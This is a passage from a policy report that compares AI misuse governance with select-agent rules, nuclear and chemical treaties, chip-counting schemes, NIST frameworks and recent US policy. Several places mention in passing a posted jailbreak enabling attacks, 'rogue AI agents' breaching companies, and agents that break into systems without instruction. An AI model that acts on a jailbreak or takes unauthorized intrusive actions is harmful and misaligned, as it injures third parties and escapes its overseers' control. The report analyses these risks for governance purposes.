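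| Responsible official | A named person on site who answers for compliance | Yes |
| FBI check and Tier 1 monitoring | Vetting of staff who can reach the weights | Yes, but not for millions of customers |
| Inventory | Register of every authorized copy | Partly, since it would omit stolen copies |
| Transfer approval | Permission before weights go to another company | Yes, for weights but not for answers |
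| Report of theft, loss or release | Report of stolen weights or serious misuse | Yes, though nobody can be sure of recovering every copy |
| Unannounced inspection | Inspection of security and records | Yes, with skilled inspectors |
| Approval for certain experiments | Permission for particular dangerous uses | Partly, since one answer can serve many purposes |

The broad definition of access would be especially useful because it would give a company a strong reason to reduce the number of people who could copy the weights. An engineer with that ability would need approval even if her job never required her to use it. RAND's experts disagreed about how far companies could cut that number, but registered laboratories average 39 approved people each, which suggests that a small group can do serious work. An AI company may find this harder because many more engineers maintain the systems that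 run its models.

A transfer rule would also close a gap in export controls, which mostly exempt published information. Under the select-agent rules, a laboratory cannot avoid needing approval by giving samples to everyone. If the same rule applied to a listed model, its developer could not publish the weights, because most people downloading them would be unregistered.

That would be a severe restriction, and it would work only on models from countries that adopted it. An American could still download a Chinese open-weight model. The law could also ban possession of that copy, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would have to search private computers for a file that looks like any other, and many harmless hobbyists would become offenders.

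A more basic difference is that customers can use an AI model remotely, without possessing it. Someone who wants to experiment with a virus normally has to have the virus, so control of possession also controls use. The regulations count the ability to "use" an agent as a form of possession, and applying that wording literally to AI would require an FBI check for every user. At the program's 2024 rate of 4,210 approvals, checking 100 million people would take about 24,000 years, and checking even 50,000 would take about 12 years.

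Possession rules therefore suit the developer's staff and business partners, while access for the wider public calls for something more like gene-synthesis screening. A DNA supplier checks both the customer and the order, much as AI companies vet users and run classifiers on their requests. But the supplier has time to question a suspicious customer before shipping anything, whereas people expect a chatbot to reply in seconds. An AI company could make time for similar checks by holding the riskiest requests until a person has reviewed them.

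### Proposals for licenses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get licenses. Neither proposal became law. Critics worried that licensing would protect large companies from smaller competitors, which is a reasonable concern when an established company proposes it. The concern is less serious if licensing covers only the few most dangerous models, as Tier 1 covers only the most dangerous pathogens.

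Some biosecurity proposals stay closer to the select-agent rules. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines, under the select-agent statutes or a similar law. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialized biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. The division makes sense because a biological tool with a few thousand expert users could require registration much more easily than a chatbot.

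Researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels," also named after biosafety levels, which would restrict access to the small share of biological data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities and leave the rest open. Possession rules suit the restricted data fairly well if they apply before anyone publishes it, since a scientist has to obtain the data to train a model on it. Such rules would do little about existing viral sequences, which are mostly public already.

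## Nuclear and chemical nonproliferation as precedents

Select-agent rules apply only in the United States, but a dangerous virus or model can come from any country. Governments have tried to address the same problem for nuclear and chemical weapons through treaties that nearly every country has joined. Both treaties cover materials that also have ordinary uses, since uranium fuels power stations and chlorine disinfects swimming pools. Nuclear inspectors mainly count material. The chemical treaty bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose, which is much closer to the problem of a customer who asks a working model for help with a crime.

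### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate toward disarmament.

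This bargain is hard to police because civilian and military work overlap. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need about 3% to 5% and bombs usually about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, also serves both purposes. The US developed it for its wartime bomb program. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), scientists later found civilian uses for it, amid unfounded concern that cheap uranium would run out.

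The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their nonproliferation commitments. It calls these checks "safeguards," a word AI developers use differently. The strictest checks apply to countries without nuclear weapons, most of which accept them on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept checks only on particular items, and the five recognized nuclear powers accept them only at selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

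### How inspectors count

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
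|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Detection is timely if it comes before the material could be made into a weapon, so inspectors need to check separated plutonium much more often than fresh power station fuel.

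Material accountancy works like a bank statement:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material missing from a plant's accounts should be zero, but a plant that handles liquids and powders can't measure them perfectly. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits at short notice.

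In 1977 an advisory group proposed planning values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

Two of the IAEA's practices suit the misuse of AI surprisingly well. First, the agency has a category for the misuse of a declared facility, such as when an operator secretly puts uranium into an inspected reactor to make plutonium. The reactor works as designed and its usual staff run it, so the case resembles an authorized user misusing a working model. Second, the agency maps every technically plausible path to a bomb without judging whether a government intends to take it. It can ignore intent because every path requires scarce material, whereas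 a cyberattack may require only a laptop and an account.

### A ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and 193 countries belong to it. It sorts some chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. This gas killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Schedule 2 falls between the other two.

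Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Outside laboratories analyze samples and must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in the OPCW's network, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Governments could set the same requirement for organizations that test AI models.

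The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers new and unlisted poisons, which would have made a list alone easy to evade.

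Chlorine is not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a water company may own tons of it. The same chlorine legally becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a bomb, even though the chemical has not changed and no security has been breached. This rule is the closest precedent for a lawful user with an unlawful aim, because it depends on the aim itself. By contrast, a pathogen list depends on the organism, an export license mostly on the destination, and NIST's three properties on the state of the information.

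The criterion also covers chemicals the drafters could not foresee. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in England. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until the following year, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

The phrase about types and quantities gives an inspector something to observe. A ton of pesticide is normal on a large farm but alarming in a city apartment. An AI company can similarly compare a scientist's questions with the research they have declared. But the comparison is weaker for a model, because one good answer may be enough to enable harm, and an answer can't be weighed and checked against a permit.

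A ban based on purpose can also be too broad. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the mailbox and door handle of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose wording seemed to cover what she did. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover a local assault. A developer that bans "harmful purposes" also has to distinguish minor acts of spite from attempts to cause a catastrophe.

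The criterion's bigger limit is that inspectors can't use it to decide where to look, though a court can use it to decide what counts as a weapon. Routine inspections still depend mostly on the schedules and on the size of a plant. AI companies are in much the same position, since their terms of service already forbid use for certain purposes.

### The record

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. The treaty is one reason the number of nuclear states is far below what well-informed people feared, but American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many governments.

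Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections while it ran a secret enrichment program. Inspectors had been checking the material that Iraq declared, and they uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded to discoveries of this kind by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives it more information and access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

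Iran illustrates the limits of even good nuclear material accounting. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The inspectors knew the amount well but could not determine from it what Iran meant to do with the material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and for months afterward the inspectors could not verify where the material was.

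Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons, by July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it could lawfully keep chlorine. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns and that Syria had used sarin again in 2017. The convention's general purpose criterion, which bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, made the chlorine attacks illegal but did not prevent them.

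The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons program until the country collapsed.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest historical match to the misuse of AI. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had money and trained chemists, and it bought ingredients through front companies, so it looked like an ordinary customer to its suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack isn't evidence that the treaty failed. According to a United Nations document, countries that have joined the treaty must now make such conduct a crime and monitor transfers of certain chemicals, partly to keep them from terrorists. Even so, the OPCW's *To exclude completely the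 possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that weapons could come from small laboratories or even people's homes. Inspectors who visit declared factories would probably never see these places.

### Computing power as the countable material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. The paper's strategy has three parts: nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states; national competitiveness; and deterrence, in which major powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

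Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of high-end chips to get a license that names each recipient and to report every resale. Inspectors would compare a data center's chips with its records, with the help of tamper-evident cameras like those used in nuclear inspections, and would watch the owner destroy obsolete chips. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a supplement that would reduce smuggling without ending it.

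Counting chips is easier than counting plutonium, because chips don't stick to the inside of pipes. Suppose somebody has removed 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 registered chips. An inspector who checks 300 of the registered places at random will find at least one gap with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cheats would adapt to chip inspections. The IAEA's list of known tricks in nuclear inspections includes dummy fuel rods and material borrowed for the day, and both have obvious equivalents for chips.

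A dangerous quantity of chips is harder to define. Training a model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold takes about three months on 30,000 H100 chips, but it could also be done in nine months on 10,000. The number of chips needed also falls as methods improve, while the significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg. At the pace of improvement between 2012 and 2023, the same three-month job would need about 3,750 chips after two years and 470 after four.

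Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. This is plausible for the giant sites that train frontier models, but 470 chips would draw less than a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Running a finished model or fine-tuning a small one takes far less power. Chip controls can therefore delay a group that wants to train its own frontier model, but do little to stop a group that downloads someone else's.

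For that reason the strategy has two other layers. Developers would secure their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, vet customers and filter requests. They would not try to secure the weights against superpowers, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider that implausible and harmful to research. Internationally, governments would agree on a red line against publishing the weights of models equal to an expert virologist.

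The red line is the most original part, and it is easy to verify in one sense, because anyone can see that a developer has published a model. But detection would always come too late, because people can download and copy weights within minutes. Even with plutonium metal, inspectors have about a week. "Expert virologist" also needs a definition. If the measure is written tests, OpenAI may already have crossed the line with its open model gpt-oss, which roughly matched o3 in biology after fine-tuning, but it probably has not if the measure is what novices achieved in a real laboratory.

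*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines which measures governments could carry out today. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development altogether, so their concerns extend well beyond terrorism. They also consider a moratorium on making new chips. Rivals could easily verify compliance because only a few dozen plants make the most advanced chips.

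| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers, spotting new chip plants | High |
| Setting a limit on training compute | High |
| Defining dangerous capabilities | Medium |
| Securing weights | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Software that monitors what chips are doing | Low |
| Models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous uses | Low |

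In these preliminary ratings, the measures that copy nuclear inspection are mostly ready, but several measures that would reveal or prevent misuse are not. Barnett and colleagues also rate self-locating chips as lacking a working prototype, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware updates to existing chips to be enough. If new hardware is needed instead, the chips already in data centers would stay untracked until their owners replaced them.

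### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature | Fissile material | Toxic chemicals | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Very scarce | Many are cheap | Few companies can make them | None once published |
| Detectability | Radiation and large plants | Samples need laboratory analysis | Good for huge sites, poor for small ones | Very poor in private hands |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs ingredients and skill | Needs an advanced factory | Nearly free |
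| Number of holders | Few | Thousands of plants | Many companies | Few before release, anyone after |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine | Most of industry | Most of modern AI | Whatever the model can do |
| Dangerous threshold | Fixed by physics | Depends on purpose and quantity | Shrinks as methods improve | Depends on imprecise tests |

Chips are scarce and hard to copy, the same features that make fissile material controllable. Model weights share these features only until somebody publishes or steals them. Until then, a few companies hold them, fewer than the organizations that hold enriched uranium, so an inspector could reasonably visit every company.

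The nuclear analogy is weakest on civilian value. Ordinary people do not use highly enriched uranium, and research reactors can mostly replace it with less enriched fuel. AI is more like chemicals, because the economy depends on the same things that could do harm, and a regime that blocked most ordinary use would not last. The preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in NTI's copy, states a wish to promote free trade in chemicals.

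An international regime for AI would therefore probably need both methods, with inspectors counting chips and a rule about purpose governing their use. Counting establishes only that a chip is where its owner declared it to be, and a correctly declared chip can still run a model that answers a poisoner's questions.

### Calls for an international inspectorate

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. The idea gained official support in September 2026, when leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. In *Dutch government publishes frontier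 AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission among its backers. The United States, China, Britain and India had not signed, although Britain's prime minister wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). They want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. The register could be useful even if he is right, since aviation authorities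 also collect reports of engineering failures.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September. They also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens to the nuclear hotline. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

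At a summit in Shenzhen nine days later, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements provides for inspectors, so each government would have to take the other's word or rely on its own spies.

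Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). He is right about published weights, but his objection applies much less to chip factories and large data centers. Politics may be the harder obstacle. The NPT never required the strongest powers to open their weapons programs to inspectors, but an AI inspectorate would be useful only if the US and China opened their best laboratories, the places they most want to keep secret.

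Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it is complying, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of automated auditors as low, and each country would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the auditor.

Defenders of verification mostly accept that it is difficult and want to start sooner. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can audit. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) warns that AI arms control will fail without a means of checking commitments. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to recommend avoiding worst-case planning, settling definitions, and doing the technical work before a political opening arrives.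 The advice about worst-case planning is sensible for two rivals deciding whether a treaty is worth having, since a check that catches most large violations can still deter them. It is less suited to terrorism, where a single missed case could cause the harm that verification is meant to prevent.

The history of nuclear testing suggests what a first agreement on AI could cover. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed only in how many inspections each side would allow on its territory per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. A comparable first treaty on AI would cover new chip factories, the largest data centers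 and the publication of dangerous weights. It would leave out what customers ask a model in private, as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

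## The Protect function and the other framework functions applied to a hazardous model

A treaty covering chip factories and data centers would still leave each AI company to deal with what its customers ask in private. A company that follows the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) might achieve every outcome of the Protect function, where it would naturally look first, and still do little about a customer who logs in properly and asks for help with an attack.

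NIST's preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) goes through the CSF's 106 subcategories and adds advice about AI to many of them. It also includes the CSF's own wording, so a reader can check whether each category covers the misuse of a working model.

### The five Protect categories

Identity and access control means limiting access to authorized users, with checks that match the risk of unauthorized access. These checks help against someone like the activist who used stolen API keys for a month, and they make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. The category also includes least privilege, the most useful idea in the Protect function for preventing misuse. But Megas and colleagues apply it to AI agents, limiting each one to the networks and files its job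 requires. A developer would have to add an equivalent for customers, such as access tiers that limit the help each customer can get.

Training in the CSF is for an organization's own personnel. Megas and colleagues want employees to learn to recognize AI-written phishing messages and to notice when a model is wrong. This training doesn't address customers who mean harm. For that, the developer would have to train the people who judge customers. A security analyst who recognizes a planned break-in may not see anything odd in a question about growing a virus, so the review team also needs biologists.

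Data security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It prevents theft of the weights and keeps customers' conversations private, but it has no effect on what the model tells a customer. A developer should also rate a model by what it can do, not only by its data, because a rule of thumb from Megas and colleagues fails for a hazardous model. They write that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while running. By that rule, a model trained only on published papers and public code would need little protection, even if it could find unknown flaws in an operating system. The developer also needs a narrow exception to the confidentiality of conversations, so that reviewers can read those of a suspected attacker.

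Platform security covers the hardware and software a model runs on, including settings, updates and logs. It also helps against misuse, because investigators rely on the logs after an attack. Megas and colleagues advise companies that defend their networks with AI to track changes to the AI's guardrail rules, and to block a new version if its safety or quality drops. A developer could do the same for the model it sells, so that nobody could switch off a classifier without leaving a record. But a new version that finds twice as many software flaws would pass these checks because its quality has improved. The developer would have to add a test for dangerous capabilities and block releases based on the results.

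Infrastructure resilience means keeping systems running through attacks, floods and busy periods. It does nothing to stop misuse and can make it worse, because a reliable service is as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. The missing outcome is a quick, rehearsed way to turn off the model or one of its abilities, which is almost the opposite of resilience.

### The other five functions

The other functions need similar additions.

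| Function | Usual purpose | With a hazardous model | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide how much cybersecurity risk the company will tolerate | The company is also deciding how much risk strangers will bear | A limit on harm to outsiders, and a named person who can stop a release |
| Identify | List assets and their weaknesses | The most valuable asset is also a hazard | Capability tests, and an account of whom the model could help someone hurt |
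| Detect | Find intrusions and unusual activity | A harmful customer may look normal | Checks on requests and answers, over weeks as well as one at a time |
| Respond | Contain an incident | The safest response may be to stop serving customers | Authority to close accounts, block an ability or withdraw the model, and a way to warn likely victims |
| Recover | Restore systems and data | The company's systems may need no repair, while the victim's loss remains | Preserved evidence, help for victims and perhaps compensation |

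Megas and colleagues suggest that after an incident involving an AI system, a company should reduce what the model can reach, study the logs and restore a stable backup. This is good advice if an attacker has tampered with the model, but if a customer has misused it, the backup can do everything the current version can. Megas and colleagues recognize a similar problem, that an earlier version may be just as easy to manipulate as the one it replaces. Automatic failover, which starts a spare copy when a system stops, could bring back a model that the company had deliberately turned off.

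### When to withdraw a service

Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak online, and attackers who use it do $3 million of damage an hour to other people. Turning the model off would cost its customers $2 million an hour. (These numbers are invented.) Some attackers would switch to another company's model, so a shutdown would prevent only part of the damage. It is worthwhile when:

damage per hour × share that a shutdown prevents > customers' loss per hour

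Here the shutdown has to prevent more than two thirds of the damage. If half the attackers can switch to another model, the shutdown saves $1.5 million an hour and costs $2 million, so the company should keep the model running while it works on a fix. Turning off only exploit writing, at a cost to customers of $100,000 an hour, would be worthwhile if it prevented just over 3% of the damage. A developer that can turn off one ability at a time will rarely have to decide whether to shut down the whole model, but its engineers have to build that control before an emergency.

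The usual measures of reliability discourage withdrawing a model from service. A service guaranteed to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for less than nine hours a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks after the Commerce Department's order in June, about 50 times that allowance. An engineering team whose bonuses depended on availability would have a strong reason to oppose a withdrawal, so somebody else should have the authority to order it.

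Of the framework's functions, Recover applies least well to a hazardous model. When the ShinyHunters affiliate used Claude to steal data belonging to a software provider's customers, Anthropic had nothing of its own to restore. The provider could repair its systems, but it couldn't make the stolen data secret again. If someone used a model to help make a pathogen, the loss could be people's lives. An AI company can preserve evidence, warn other targets and pay for some of the damage after an attack, but it has to do most of what it can for victims beforehand.

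### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues divide their advice into three areas. Secure covers protecting an organization's AI systems, Defend covers using AI to improve the organization's cybersecurity, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. For each area, they rate every subcategory as a high, moderate or foundational priority.

In Thwart, Megas and colleagues advise organizations on defending themselves against attackers who use AI. They write that AI can find exploitable weaknesses, speed up attacks and give "uplift" to unsophisticated attackers. They give high priority to handling reports of vulnerabilities, for example, because attackers with AI can exploit them quickly and at scale. A hospital can use that advice, and so can an AI company protecting its own network, but it doesn't cover how the company can keep its model from helping an attacker.

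The draft does treat an organization's own AI as a possible source of trouble inside the organization. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems their own identities, restricting agents' network access, and limiting or forbidding their ability to run arbitrary code. Like Nadella's proposal to treat models as insider risks, these measures help little when a model causes harm by answering a customer correctly. The draft's discussion of monitoring AI tool use covers the organization's personnel, not its customers.

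This omission follows from the draft's scope, which is limited to cybersecurity. It is also understandable given the audience. The draft's examples include restaurants that forecast demand and insurers that set premiums, and very few such organizations will sell a model that can break into an operating system.

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026. According to NIST's preview of the results, participants asked for consistent terms, practical examples, more on AI agents and advice that would not quickly become outdated. The concern closest to misuse was "insider threats posed by AI," which again puts the danger inside the organization. The abstract of the final report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), lists governance, AI attack surfaces and AI-enabled defense among the main themes, but not misuse by a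 provider's customers.

The draft could still change. NIST received more than 1,400 comments. It scheduled three working sessions for April and May, one of them partly about AI agents (NIST, 2026). The next draft was still in preparation when the workshop report came out in August.

### NIST's draft guidelines on misuse

NIST covers misuse by customers in a separate document. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, offers voluntary guidelines for developers of large general-purpose models. A footnote distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use, which the CSF does not do. Unauthorized access is an intrusion by someone without permission. Unauthorized use is when someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose, for instance by jailbreaking it or breaking its terms of service.

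The guidelines set seven objectives:

1. Identify the risk. Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from similar models already in use. It then describes who might misuse the model, what steps the attack would take and which steps the model would make easier.
2. Plan. The developer matches each expected ability to protections and budgets enough time and money for them.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. A developer that depends on secrecy to prevent misuse should halt development if it cannot adequately manage the risk of theft.
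4. Measure. Cheap tests come first, and more realistic ones follow if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers also try to defeat the safeguards, with at least as much information as an attacker would have.
5. Mitigate before release. The developer estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and leaves a margin for what it may have missed. If the risk is still too high, it changes or delays the release.
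6. Monitor and respond. Software looks for misuse, people check what it finds, and the company rehearses emergencies. It also protects and pays outside researchers who report problems.
7. Disclose. The developer publishes its methods and results and shares confirmed cases of misuse.

Only the third objective is mainly about traditional security, and it uses "protect" in a narrow sense. Most of what a developer would do about a harmful customer falls under the fourth, fifth and sixth objectives. The U.S. AI Safety Institute already accepts in an official document that an outage may be a safe response, since it lists withdrawing a model as a possible response if misuse becomes severe enough.

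Its method for assessing risk resembles the formula for expected harm. Developers should consider how many malicious people there are, what they could do with other tools, and how well society could defend itself.

The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, so they leave out agents that break into companies without being told to and beginners who accidentally make attack code that spreads. They also exclude smaller specialized models, such as those trained on proteins.

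Commenters on the first draft, released in July 2024, complained that it put too much responsibility on a model's original developer, suited open-weight models poorly, and paid too little attention to marginal risk, the additional risk a model creates. The second draft addresses much of this criticism. It applies explicitly to marginal risk and advises eight other groups, from cloud companies to users. It also concedes that safeguards are often "brittle" and that methods for testing them are new.

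The second draft came out in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied its definition of a dual-use model. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the guidelines appear never to have been finalized. They remain useful as a checklist, but no company has to follow them.

### Frameworks that start from a model's capability

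The largest developers' own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, also start from what a model can do, and they treat security and misuse as separate problems. This separation makes it harder for a company to claim that it has addressed misuse by securing its servers.

Governments have adopted a similar structure, as in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025.

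| Framework | Models covered | Protection of weights | Measures against misuse | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Those that reach the company's thresholds | Security standards | Separate deployment safeguards | Company policy, enforceable in part under SB 53 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Large general-purpose models with dangerous abilities | Objective 3 | Mainly objectives 4 to 6 | Voluntary draft |
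| EU Code, safety and security chapter | The most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Security mitigations" | "Safety mitigations," such as refusals, filters and vetted access | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law |
| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks | State law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
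| US order of June 2, 2026 | Models that pass a classified test of cyber ability | No general standard | Early access for the government and trusted partners | Voluntary |

The EU Code excuses a company from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because stealing such a model would give a thief little that isn't already free to download. The Code's reporting rules cover harm to other people as well as the company's own losses. Signatories must report the theft of weights within five days of learning of it, and a death linked to their model within ten.

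SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns part of a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty. The state doesn't set the level of protection, however, so a company with a modest framework has less to comply with.

The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also treats cyber misuse differently from weapons misuse. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack that a model carried out under a person's direction would apparently fall outside that part of the definition, even though a harmful user is the more familiar danger. A theft of weights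 is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, by which time a report is of limited use.

### The order of June 2 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's approach instead depends on the government seeing models early. His June 2 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

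The order has strengths. The agency can compare a model with secret information about attacks, which no company has. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. These measures protect the people a model might help someone attack, which the CSF's Recover function cannot do once an attack has happened.

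But the tests are only for cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not become a covered model for that reason. The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to require a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers could reasonably doubt how voluntary the system would be.

An official confirmed on August 3 that the government had finished the framework for these reviews but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Rogue AI agents had breached companies weeks earlier (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had still not released the document by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,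 2026).

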